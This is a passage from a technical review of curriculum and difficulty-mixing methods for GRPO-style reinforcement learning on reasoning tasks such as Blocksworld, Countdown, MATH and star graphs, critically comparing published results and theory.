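GRPO by default draws from all four levels equally. This avoids forgetting, but a quarter of the problems are hard from the first step, when the model can rarely solve them. E2H Reasoner instead changes each level's probability during training. The levels are numbered k = 0, 1, 2, 3, and t is the current step out of T.

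The cosine schedule gives level k the weight

α(3 − k) + (1 − α)k, with α = ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

and divides by the sum of the weights, which is always 6. At the start α is 1, so the weights are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 50%, 33%, 17% and 0%. Halfway through, all levels are equally likely. At the end the probabilities are those of the start in reverse.

The Gaussian schedule places the levels at the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and moves a bell-shaped window along it. The weight of level k is

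exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), with x = 3(t/T)^β

The window's width is σ, and β sets its pace. With β below 1, the window moves quickly at first, so the model spends less time on the easy levels. If β and σ are both 0.5, then a quarter of the way through training, x = 3 × √0.25 = 1.5, halfway between easy and medium. These two levels each get a weight of exp(−0.5), about 0.607, while trivial and hard each get exp(−4.5), about 0.011. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives probabilities of about 49% each for easy and medium and about 1% each for trivial and hard.

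Parashar and colleagues tried three settings of β and σ. A quarter of the way through training, they differ widely.

| Schedule | Trivial | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cosine | 43% | 31% | 19% | 7% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 1% | 18% | 54% | 27% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

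The first Gaussian setting moves quickly to the harder levels but keeps a broad mix, while the last is close to a traditional curriculum. These figures come from the published formula, and the software may deviate from it. In the paper's count for Blocksworld with both parameters at 0.5, 13% of the training samples were trivial problems, whereas the formula gives about 5%.

### Results for a small model

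The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved hard-level problems after each kind of training. Every run had 1,600 GRPO steps with eight rollouts per problem, and the figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Training problems | Blocksworld, 6 moves | Countdown, 5 numbers | MATH, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0% | 0.1% | 17.6% |
| Hard only | 0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
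| Medium and hard | 0% | 19.2% | 42.5% |
| Easy, medium and hard | 0% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| All four, even mix | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| All four, one level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| All four, cosine | 0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| All four, Gaussian (0.25, 0.75) | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| All four, Gaussian (0.5, 0.5) | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| All four, Gaussian (0.75, 0.25) | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

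Blocksworld shows the zero-reward barrier most clearly. Before training, the model solved 4% of the one-move problems and none of the longer ones. After training on six-move problems alone, it scored 0% on every level. With four-move problems added, it solved 2% of the one-move problems and nothing else. Adding two-move problems as well let it solve 55.5% of those, but still none of the six-move ones. It solved 21.1% of the six-move problems only when one-move problems were also included. The test uses the model's single most likely answer to each problem, whereas training samples answers at random, so a model that scores 0% may still succeed occasionally during training. Such successes probably allowed it to start learning the two-move problems.

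The reward complicates the comparison with theory because it gives partial credit to wrong answers in the correct format. A group of eight failures can therefore still update the model if some answers are better formatted than others, though such updates evidently didn't teach it to plan.

The results on Countdown were different. The base model solved only 0.1% of the five-number puzzles, but this weak signal was enough for training on those puzzles alone to raise the score to 18.1%. Adding the three easier levels in equal parts did not improve the score on five-number puzzles, though it helped a great deal on the smaller ones. The schedule more than doubled the five-number score, to 41.0%. The model trained on the schedule also solved 19.2% of the six-number puzzles, which it had never trained on, compared with 9.2% after the even mix and 5.3% after direct training on six numbers.

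On MATH, where the base model could already solve some problems at every level, the easier problems added about 8 points and the best schedule added about 2 more. Training directly on level 5 lowered the model's score on that level from 8.2% to 3.7%.

### Failures and doubtful comparisons

The cosine schedule scored 0% on the six-move problems, compared with 21.1% for the even mix. Over a whole run, both draw the same number of problems from each level (3,200 of each on Blocksworld), so the order alone caused the difference. Llama 3.2 3B did even worse after cosine training, solving all one-move problems but no others, and no Countdown problems with four or more numbers. Parashar and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. They think the schedule spends too long on trivial problems, where rewards are plentiful, and by the time hard problems become common, the model has learned behavior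 that doesn't earn rewards on them.

In a further experiment, combining the cosine schedule with DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all incorrect, raised the share of four-move problems the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved from 15.5% to 96.4%. Spending the updates on groups that provide a learning signal seems to have prevented the collapse. The cosine schedule also did well where the base model was stronger, with the best result of any schedule on level 5 of MATH (28.6%, against 25.7% for the even mix).

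The Gaussian results look better in the headline comparison than they would for someone who had to choose a setting in advance, because Parashar and colleagues report the best of three settings for each task. The setting that did best on Blocksworld barely beat the even mix on Countdown, at 18.9% to 18.1%, and the setting that did best on Countdown did worse than the even mix on Blocksworld. The researchers say that the method doesn't need extensive tuning, and three runs are few, but choosing a setting by its test score inflates the result.

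The baseline's reported score also varies between the paper's tables. On six-move Blocksworld, the even mix is listed at 21.1% in one table and 26.3% in another, for what appears to be the same model and method, so the gain from the Gaussian schedule is either 12 points or 7. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on five-number Countdown, the even mix scores 41.7% and the best Gaussian run 60.7% in one table, compared with 23.6% and 43.5% in another. The Gaussian run leads by 19 or 20 points in both tables, but the absolute scores are uncertain.

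That larger model also provides the strongest evidence against the curriculum. Trained only on six-move Blocksworld problems, it solved 72.4% of them, compared with 53.3% under the best schedule. On eight-move problems, which it hadn't seen in training, it solved 48.3%, compared with 23.2%. Its base version had solved about 1% of the six-move problems, and training directly on the target task may work better when the base model can already solve it occasionally. The starting score can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama 3.2 3B also began at about 1% on six-move problems and solved none after training only on them.

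Reinforcement learning is also not always the best method. Supervised fine-tuning on complete solutions raised the smaller Qwen model's score on six-move Blocksworld to 55.3%, well above the result of any reinforcement learning schedule. On Countdown, the same approach reached only 4.6% with five numbers and 0% with six. Parashar and colleagues attribute the difference to the test problems resembling the training problems much more closely in Blocksworld.

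The gains on the two tasks without official levels are modest. With the best Gaussian setting, the smaller model averaged 78.7% on GSM8K and 66.1% on AQuA, compared with 77.1% and 63.3% with the even mix. Its score on the hardest group of AQuA questions rose from 21.0% to 34.2%, but the reported percentages fit a group of 38 questions, so the difference is about five questions.

The same caution applies to AIME, a demanding American mathematics contest. The 2024 edition has 30 problems. After training on MATH with either schedule, the smaller Qwen model doubled its score from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one problem to two. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved five instead of three. In their conference slides, Parashar and colleagues also say that their method lets models solve problems they had failed to solve in up to 256 attempts. This claim bears on the dispute over whether reinforcement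 learning creates new abilities.

### Testing the theory behind the method

Parashar and colleagues support their method with two theorems. Both treat training as approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how much reward each action leads to and shifting the policy toward the actions with the highest estimates. GRPO, the algorithm used in the experiments, doesn't estimate rewards for individual actions, so the theorems describe a related algorithm instead.

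The first theorem bounds how far the final policy can fall short of the best one. With K levels, the bound has the form

shortfall ≤ (training errors, summed over all levels) + ‖Q*_K − Q*_1‖ + … + ‖Q*_K − Q*_(K−1)‖

Here Q*_k stands for the rewards that the best policy for level k can expect from each action, and the double bars measure the distance between two levels. More training shrinks the first part of the bound but not the distances. Every extra level adds another distance term, while direct training on the target has none. The theorem therefore shows that a curriculum won't end up too far off if its levels resemble the target, but not that it ends up closer than direct training would.

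The proof also has a gap. One step replaces the error at the start of a level with the error at the end, so the result no longer depends on the starting policy, even though a curriculum is supposed to provide a better starting policy for the hard level.

The second theorem compares the number of samples that the curriculum and direct learning need. Let M_K be the number that the final stage needs once the earlier stages are done. The theorem assumes that direct learning needs m·M_K samples, where m > 1, and that each earlier stage needs fewer samples than the next by a factor of (e·l)². Here e (not the base of natural logarithms) is the factor by which the allowed error grows with each step back to an earlier stage, and l is the factor by which a constant reflecting the stage's difficulty shrinks. The curriculum needs fewer samples than direct learning if the earlier stages together need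 fewer than (m − 1)·M_K.

In the paper's example, K is 3 and e·l is 1.4. The second stage takes 1/1.4², or 51%, as much compute as the final one, and the first takes 1/1.4⁴, or 26%. Together they add 77%, so the curriculum saves compute only if m is more than about 1.77. The paper sets m to 1.8, which makes the saving less than 2%. More importantly, m represents the whole benefit of learning the easier levels first, and the theorem assumes its value instead of deriving it.

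Bu and colleagues partly fill this gap by calculating the compute needed for direct learning from how rare correct solutions are under the base model. In the earlier example of six steps with ten options each, m would be about 100,000, because direct learning needs a million rollouts per success and the final stage needs ten. At that ratio, the compute used in the earlier stages hardly matters, but a ratio this large requires difficulty to rise gradually from stage to stage.

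The Blocksworld runs suggest that m differs greatly between models. The smaller Qwen model learned nothing from 12,800 hard problems. The larger one learned more from 12,800 hard problems than from any mixture of the same size, so the curriculum did not help it. Parashar and colleagues report that their schedules are 2.5 to 3 times more sample-efficient than training on hard problems alone, but this figure counts only the hard problems in a run (3,580 in one Gaussian run), and every run used 12,800 problems in total.

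### Does the order matter if the easy problems are there?

In the Blocksworld experiments, including the trivial problems made learning possible, and the right schedule then improved it. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested the effect of scheduling alone. They trained several models with GRPO on the same synthetic word problems and logic puzzles for the same number of updates, either in order of difficulty or in random order, and found no consistent difference.

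In one test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained on word problems with one to five steps. On problems with eleven or more steps, its accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order. On another type of problem, where the model had to combine 16 or more quantities, accuracy rose from 0% to 53% with random order and to 52% with easy-to-hard order. Reversing the order or mixing the levels in other ways also made little difference.

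These models mostly had no barrier to overcome. Before training, the Llama model already solved 95% of the one-step word problems and 39% of the five-step ones, and even in random order it saw easy problems from the first update. A curriculum helps less in such a case. The result fits the MATH column above, where all the schedules came within about 2 points of the even mix. It doesn't explain Countdown, where the best schedule more than doubled the even mix's score. Mordig and colleagues also note that order might affect how fast a model learns, but they didn't study this.

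*GraphDancer* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions by exploring a network of linked facts. A pure easy-to-hard Gaussian schedule averaged 42.3, about the same as random order. The average rose to 45.0 with a compromise schedule that also kept some problems from every level throughout training. Forgetting is a plausible reason for the difference, though this experiment used an older algorithm, PPO, instead of GRPO.

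### How hard should the problems get?

A schedule fixed in advance can't respond to how quickly the model improves. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, let the training data decide. Their method keeps a running score for each difficulty level, equal to the average size of the advantages that the level has recently produced, and picks levels with high scores more often. For a problem with success rate p, the expected size of the advantage in GRPO is

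2√(p(1 − p))

This value is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 0.6 at 10% and 0.2 at 1%. The formula assumes a very large group. With eight rollouts and a 1% success rate, every rollout fails in most groups, so the average is only about 0.05. The method therefore favours problems that the model solves about half the time, and automatically selects harder ones as the model improves. In the experiments, it first selected problems of average difficulty or below, then harder ones. It also selected harder problems for a seven-billion-parameter model than for a three-billion-parameter model.

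Chen and colleagues trained two models on three difficulty levels of Countdown and tested them on a harder fourth level. The smaller model solved 54.2% of the test puzzles with their method, 47.9% with random order and 32.1% with a strict easy-to-hard order. The larger model did slightly better with random order (56.6%) than with their method (55.5%). Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can handle hard problems early and needs less guidance. The strict order did worst for both models, probably because it kept them on easy problems for too long.

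Parashar and colleagues object that solving half the problems at one level may be too little preparation for the next, just as a student who is only halfway competent at school mathematics will struggle with calculus. In their tests with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the self-evolving curriculum scored 17.8% on five-number Countdown and 13.8% on six-move Blocksworld, while the best Gaussian schedule scored 41.0% and 32.9%. The two were level on MATH. The comparison somewhat favours the Gaussian schedule, since they ran the rival method with its published settings and their own with the best of three. They acknowledge that a schedule that adapts during training might do better, and *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026) proposes a version of the Gaussian schedule that follows the model's progress.

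Studies that compare fixed groups of problems disagree about which difficulty is best for training. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) found the largest gains from the hardest problems, because models soon solve easy ones on every attempt and stop learning from them. The share of problems that models still solved on only some attempts during training accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how much the models improved. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found that problems of medium difficulty worked best for all three of its models, and that training on hard problems alone lowered their average scores by 5.8, 11.2 and 1.1 points.

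The two findings are compatible if "hard" means problems the model sometimes solves in one and problems it never solves in the other. The first kind keeps supplying a training signal for a long time, while the second supplies none. The best difficulty may also change during a run. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) reports larger gains from easier problems early in training and from harder ones once progress has levelled off.

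Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested how hard training problems should be. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K and remeasured difficulty during training, using eight rollouts per problem. One version always trained on medium problems, which the model currently solved three to five times out of eight. A staged version moved through five overlapping bands, from problems the model solved five to seven times to problems it solved one to three times. It moved to the next band when accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving.

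| Training | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Always medium (3 to 5 of 8 correct) | 64.5% |
| Staged, at the moderately hard band (2 to 4 of 8) | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at the hardest band (1 to 3 of 8) | 64.1% |

The staged version at the moderately hard band beat the medium-only version in all three runs, by 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1 points. If anything, the comparison is unfair to the staged version, because Li and colleagues report the highest test score each run reached for the first three rows but chose the staged checkpoint without looking at the test. Still, the gaps are small. In two of the three runs, the staged version beat the fixed easy-to-hard order by less than half a point, or a handful of questions. It also trained on a smaller pool of problems than the others.

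The fixed order did this well even though its difficulty estimates went out of date. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 problems through a run of plain GRPO and found that only 56 of the 270 that began in the medium band were still in it at the end. The overall difficulty ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.81 between the start and end of the run. This gives some support to setting levels only once, as E2H Reasoner does. Old estimates can be enough for a schedule that needs only a rough order, but a schedule that aims for a particular success rate needs regular updates.

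The cause of the drop at the hardest band is less clear. It can't be a complete lack of signal, because every problem in that band had at least one success in eight attempts. Li and colleagues conclude that the problems had become too difficult, but the extra training itself may be the cause. In two of the three runs, accuracy on the separate problem set fell by 9 and 12 points when the model stayed at the moderately hard band for another 100 updates. Test accuracy in two of the three medium-only runs also changed by more than 2 points within 100 updates, even though the difficulty stayed the same.

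## Mixing in easier instances when every attempt fails

In the Blocksworld runs, a small model learned to write six-move plans only when its training set also contained one-move problems. Those runs didn't test whether a better algorithm could have learned from the hard problems alone. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this on a puzzle that their base model never solved. All four algorithms they tried failed, including three designed to get more out of sparse rewards. The simplest of the four succeeded once they added easier puzzles to the training set.

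### A puzzle with no rewards

The puzzle, which comes from a 2024 paper by Bachmann and Nagarajan, uses a star graph. This is a central node with several branches, each a single line of nodes. A small example has three branches of three nodes, counting the center each time:

```
97 – 124 – 199
97 – 285 – 182
97 –  81 – 252
```

The model gets the links as a jumbled list instead of this drawing: 81,252 97,124 285,182 97,285 97,81 124,199. It has to find the path from 97 to 252, and the correct answer is 97, 81, 252. A program scores the answer 1 if it exactly matches the true path and 0 otherwise.

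The three links that start at 97 don't show which branch leads to 252. A model that works outward has to follow a branch to its tip and return to the center if it ends at the wrong node. It could also work backward from 252, since every node has only one link toward the center. Either way, the answer depends on several lookups in a row. The puzzle requires no outside knowledge, and a program can generate it at any size.

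The target was a graph with ten branches of ten nodes (10×10). The correct path uses nine of the 90 links in the list. A model that followed one random branch without mistakes would be right one time in ten, so 41% of groups of five rollouts would contain a success. The base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, earned no reward during training, so it must have failed to follow long branches reliably, in addition to having difficulty choosing the right one.

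Prakash and Buvanesh used groups of five rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens. They generally stopped each run after 1,000 updates or 24 hours on four H100 processors, whichever came first. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even likelier and so produces fewer unusual attempts. They excluded training on worked solutions to isolate methods that learn from rewards. In a blog post on the same work, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that imitating a stronger model's solutions helped on this puzzle.

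### Why four algorithms failed

Dr. GRPO, the simplest of the four, is a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When all five rewards are 0, every advantage is also 0, so Dr. GRPO failed as expected.

*VinePPO* (2024) addresses a different weakness of GRPO: it gives every token in a rollout the same credit. VinePPO cuts a rollout into steps and samples continuations from the points just before and just after each step. A step's advantage is the success rate of the continuations that start after it minus the success rate of those that start before it. If none of three continuations from before a step succeed and two of three from after it do, the step's advantage is +0.67. Partial progress earns credit only if some continuation goes on to solve the whole problem, so when none ever does, every step's advantage is zero. Prakash and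 Buvanesh sampled more continuations and trained for about five times as long to make up for slower updates, and still saw no success.

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) also scores steps by the change in the chance of success, but a separate helper model writes the continuations. The method adds this step score, multiplied by five in these runs, to the ordinary advantage. The standard helper is the best of four attempts by a reference copy of the base model, which never solves the target either, so Prakash and Buvanesh trained two better helpers. One, trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes (5×5), solved about 65% of the 10×10 graphs. The other, trained on an equal mix of the two sizes, solved about 85%.

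With these helpers, about 50% and 60% of the steps got a nonzero score, but the model still never solved the target. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words that filled the available space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model being trained, so the steps that were useful to them didn't help the model.

Noise may have contributed, because each share came from only three continuations. If a helper had a 50% chance of success both before and after a useless step, the two measured shares would still differ 69% of the time. A nonzero score is therefore weak evidence that a step helped. The remedy also has a practical problem, because anyone who has trained such a helper already has a model that solves most of the target.

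The last method, from Chow and colleagues, trains the model to get at least one of N attempts right instead of maximizing its average score. The hope is that more varied attempts will include a first success. If f is the probability that an attempt fails, the method weights successes and failures by

success: N·f^(N−1) / (1 − f^N)

failure: N·(1 − f^(N−1)) / (1 − f^N)

Prakash and Buvanesh used N = 8. When 80% of attempts fail, a success gets a weight of 2.0 and a failure 7.6. When 99% fail, a success gets about 97 and a failure 7.0. They attribute the method's collapse to large negative updates that arise when failure is nearly certain. By the formula, though, the weight on failures is always between 7 and 8. The difference on a hopeless problem is the lack of successes to balance the failures, so nearly every update only lowers the probability of what the model just wrote.

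Capping the weights at 3 didn't help. Even on 5×5 graphs, which Dr. GRPO can learn, the model's answers turned into long strings of repeated characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the base model prevented this, but then the model learned nothing.

All four algorithms solved 3×3 graphs, where the base model started at about 20%, and VinePPO needed fewer updates than Dr. GRPO. A simple programming error therefore probably doesn't explain the failures on the target. However, the researchers had the original code for VinePPO but not for progress rewards or best-of-N training, so the comparison depends partly on their own versions of those two methods. Their version of progress rewards estimates each step's value from a few continuations, whereas the original trains a network to predict it.

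In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) also found this weakness in best-of-N objectives. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. Rewarding success within k attempts made fewer of these problems solvable than ordinary training did, and larger values of k made the results worse. The researchers point out that pass@k can't rise on a problem unless pass@1 does.

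### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training set. They mixed the 10×10 graphs with equal shares of one or more easier kinds of graph.

| Graphs added | 10×10 solved? | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Nothing |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes, about 85% | A search that works on both sizes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No | To try two branches and then answer |
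| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No | To look up a single link |
| All three kinds | Yes | To solve every kind in the mix |

In both failed mixes, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. With branches of two nodes, the destination is always next to the center, so the correct answer consists of the two numbers already given in the question. A model can earn full reward on these graphs without following a branch. On harder graphs, the trained model's written reasoning showed no sign of backtracking.

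The two-branch graphs require the model to follow a branch, but they also reward stopping after two branches. The model apparently also failed to learn to follow branches of ten nodes, even though it had trained on branches of five, because stopping early would not by itself produce a score of zero on the target. If the model could follow any two of the ten branches to the end, it would find the destination a fifth of the time, and two thirds of the groups of five attempts would contain a success.

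These results show the risk of choosing easy problems by success rate alone. The model learned to solve all three kinds of easier graph, but only the 5×5 graphs required it both to follow a branch and to try several. For many tasks, it is hard to know in advance which easy problems require the same skills as the target problems. Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every easier kind available. In their test, mixing the two unhelpful kinds with the 5×5 graphs did no lasting harm, and the reward on the full mix reached 1.0.

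### Reusable skills, or simple transfer?

Prakash and Buvanesh offer a possible explanation of the result in terms of skills. A model that starts from nothing has to search all possible sequences of tokens for a correct one. On the 5×5 graphs, the model learns sequences that belong together, such as following a branch to its tip and going back, or trying the branches one after another. On the 10×10 graphs, it can then search among combinations of these routines, which are far fewer than the possible sequences of tokens. Prakash and Buvanesh warn that descriptions like "backtracking" may not match what the model has learned.

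Ran-Milo and colleagues found more direct evidence of a reusable routine in their experiments with systems of equations. For a version where the relevant variables form a single chain, they used a language model to classify 100 correct solutions by their trained model. In 98 of them, the trained model first traced the chain back from the variable in question and then computed the values forward. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so it didn't require this procedure.

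The helper models' results suggest a simpler explanation for the star-graph result. The helper trained only on 5×5 graphs already solved about 65% of the 10×10 graphs. At that rate, over 99% of groups of five attempts would contain a success if all the graphs were equally hard. The hard graphs in the mix may therefore have contributed nothing until training on the easy ones made them solvable. Ordinary reinforcement learning could then raise the score from about 65% to 85%. On this reading, the model never had to discover how to combine skills on the hard graphs, because what it learned on 5×5 graphs worked on longer and wider ones with little change.

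The two accounts are compatible, since a routine that transfers this well is a reusable skill, but they imply different results on other tasks. If most of the gain is direct transfer, mixing will work when the hard problem is a larger version of the easy one, but may fail when the hard problem requires something the easy ones never do. Training first on 5×5 graphs and only then on 10×10 graphs would show whether including the hard problems early does anything besides use compute.

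Transfer far below 65% can still be useful. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a small rise from near zero makes mixed groups much more common. With groups of five, raising the success rate from zero to 2% gives nearly one group in ten a learning signal.

### Where easier problems didn't help

Prakash and Buvanesh tested one small model on one synthetic task. They expect larger models to fail in the same way on larger graphs, but they leave open whether their findings apply to mathematics or programming.

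Mathematics experiments by Qu and colleagues give reason to doubt that mixing in easier problems helps. They combined 256 problems that the base model had never solved with 256 that it solved about 30% of the time. At first, pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster than it did in training on the hard problems alone, but it soon levelled off at a lower value. When they added problems that the model solved about 60% of the time, even fewer of the hard problems became solvable. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn rewards at the expense of the others.

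They also trained on just two problems at a time, one hard and one easy. When the easy problem's wording differed greatly from the hard one's, the model took much longer to solve the hard problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of a closely related easy problem. Its main text reports slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, while a figure caption reports much slower learning. Either way, a related problem was less harmful than an unrelated one of the same difficulty.

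The transfer result helps explain the contrast with the star graphs. The same procedure solves every star graph, whereas two competition problems may have almost nothing in common beyond being mathematics. The hard problems in this experiment also weren't completely out of reach, since training on them alone eventually produced rewards on about 6% of them. When hard problems can provide some signal of their own, easy ones compete with them for the model's capacity to change.

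Hard problems can also interfere with learning from easy ones. On a different graph-reasoning task with at most 500 training examples, *Learning from Less* (2026) found that training on only easy examples gave the best test performance. In the mixed-difficulty runs, many rollouts hit the token limit before reaching an answer, and the reward on validation problems stayed negative.

### Newer algorithms for failed groups

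Several later methods go back to changing the algorithm rather than the choice of problems. They differ in whether they can learn from a group of attempts that all fail.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success rate p instead of p itself. The slope of log p is 1/p, so improvements on rarely solved problems count for much more. MaxRL makes a small change to GRPO, dividing each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation. The table gives the advantages of a success and a failure in a group of 16.

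| Successes in the group | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.5 / −0.5 | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 |
| 1 | +0.94 / −0.06 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +15 / −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MaxRL learns a lot from a single success, but it skips a group that has none. In its maze experiment, the researchers first gave a tiny model some supervised training so that it would solve at least a few mazes. After that, MaxRL with 16 rollouts per maze beat GRPO with 128. When they trained two Qwen models on mathematics, MaxRL also left fewer problems without a correct rollout than GRPO did. By learning more from problems the model has just begun to solve, MaxRL can reduce the number of all-fail groups over time. But on the 10×10 graphs alone, it would have had no correct rollouts to learn from.

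Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, do act on all-fail groups. Their method, RL-ZVP, gives each token in such a group the advantage

−α × (highest entropy in the rollout − entropy of this token)

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large where entropy is low and falls to zero at the token with the highest entropy. The idea is that high-entropy tokens often mark points where the reasoning branches, and the model should stay free to try those branches again.

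On six mathematics benchmarks, RL-ZVP beat GRPO by an average of 2.8 points with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 5.2 points with an eight-billion-parameter one. The method also rewards groups in which every rollout succeeds, so these gains don't come from failed groups alone. Like the fixed baseline of Nie and colleagues, its penalty moves the model away from failed attempts without showing it a correct one. The best-of-N runs on star graphs show how badly training can go when all it does is push the model away from failures, although RL-ZVP's penalties are different and nobody seems to have tried it on that puzzle.

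*LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (Ding, 2026) goes further by putting correct solutions into the failed groups. When all 16 rollouts for a problem fail, LSPO attaches an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to the model and trains the adapter for four steps on worked solutions to the failed problems. The model then tries those problems again with the adapter on, and any successes replace failed rollouts in the group. The reinforcement learning update changes only the original weights and corrects for the new rollouts having come from the adapted model. LSPO then discards the adapter.

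Across five runs, this produced at least one success in 4,680 of 10,864 all-fail groups (43%). Only 5.8% of the new rollouts were correct, but one per group is enough for GRPO to learn from. The adapter doesn't account for the whole 43%, because a second set of 16 attempts without it would also have produced a success in some of these groups.

Averaged over four benchmarks and four values of k, LSPO reached 59.9%, compared with 56.1% for the same training without the adapter. Both figures use each run's best score on each measure. The comparison run never used the worked solutions, so the gain may come as much from having them as from the way LSPO uses them. LSPO also needs a full solution to each problem, which Prakash and Buvanesh had ruled out.

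In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a follow-up on star graphs, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) obtained their first successes by changing the prompt. They used a version of the puzzle on which their base model earned almost no reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward stayed near zero for about 250 steps before rising, so a few rare successes were apparently enough to start learning. When a second language model rewrote the prompt after reading failed attempts and feedback on where each path broke, rewards appeared by about step 50. With the early prompts, the model solved only a few graphs, but those successes were enough for reinforcement learning to build on. The feedback on broken paths contains more information than a right-or-wrong reward, but it requires a checker that can find the first wrong link.

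## Building long problems by chaining short ones

The star-graph experiments started from a hard problem and added easier ones of the same kind. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) instead built hard problems by chaining together ones that their base model could mostly solve. They trained first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The method suits the common situation where short problems with known answers are plentiful but long ones are hard to obtain.

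### How the chains work

In a chain, each answer supplies a number for the next problem. A chain of three might look like this:

1. Mara fills 4 baskets with 6 apples each. How many apples does she have?
2. In the morning, a café sells as many cups of tea as the answer to problem 1. In the afternoon it sells half as many. How many cups does it sell that day?
3. Jonas has as many stickers as the answer to problem 2. He keeps 8 and divides the rest equally among 4 friends. How many does each friend get?

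The answers are 24, 36 and 7. The model receives all three problems in one prompt and is rewarded only if its final answer is 7. If it leaves out the morning's sales in problem 2, it carries 12 into problem 3, gets 1 and receives no reward, even though the rest of its work is right.

This example uses substitution, which inserts the earlier answer into the next problem and recalculates the correct result. A second method keeps the later problem's numbers but expresses one of them in terms of the earlier answer. If Jonas originally had 40 stickers, the new problem would say he had "4 more than the answer to problem 2", and the correct answer would still be 8. Motwani and colleagues used substitution for their main experiments on GSM8K and the second method for a smaller experiment on MATH. Neither method requires people to write new problems or label intermediate steps.

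### Why accuracy on one problem doesn't predict accuracy on a chain

The base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, solved 82.8% of single GSM8K problems. If its errors were independent, it would solve 0.828², or 68.5%, of two-problem chains. It solved 35.1%. To describe the gap, Motwani and colleagues write the probability that everything is still correct after problem j as

s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1), with s_0 = 1

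Here p is the accuracy on a single problem, and σ_1 is 1. The factor σ_j stands for the skills that a chain of length j requires beyond solving single problems and handling shorter chains, such as keeping track of earlier results and using the right one. If every σ_j were 1, the formula would reduce to the case of independent errors. Solving the formula for σ_j with the published accuracies gives the last two columns below.

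| Problems in chain | Predicted from independent errors | Base model's accuracy | σ_j before training | σ_j after all five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Most of the improvement from training came from σ_2 and σ_4, since p rose only from 82.8% to 86.0%. The values before training fluctuate instead of falling steadily with length, perhaps because the test chains of each length contain different problems.

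Motwani and colleagues suspect that the gap measured by σ_j comes from poor tracking of intermediate values. In the failed answer they analyse, the untrained model carries a wrong number forward, but it also makes ordinary mistakes, such as subtracting party guests from gallons of root beer. *R-Horizon* (2025) tested 25 reasoning models on similar chains and found that errors in passing a value from one problem to the next were relatively rare. As chains grew, the models made many more mistakes within individual problems and often stopped before reaching the last one. Errors clustered around 4,000 to 6,000 tokens into the answer for a seven-billion-parameter model, and around 8,000 to 10,000 for a 32-billion-parameter model. This suggests that models become less reliable as their own reasoning gets longer, regardless of what they have to keep track of.

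Substitution may also explain part of the gap, because it can put awkward numbers into a problem, while p comes from problems with their original numbers. In the MATH experiment, which kept the original numbers, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 74.0% of single problems and 52.6% of two-problem chains, close to the 54.8% that independent errors would give. That experiment also used a different model and different problems, so the linking method may not be why the gap was small. *R-Horizon* also kept the original numbers but still found large gaps. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, solved 87.3% of single AIME 2025 problems but only 24.6% of chains of five, about half of what independent errors would predict.

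### What staged training achieved

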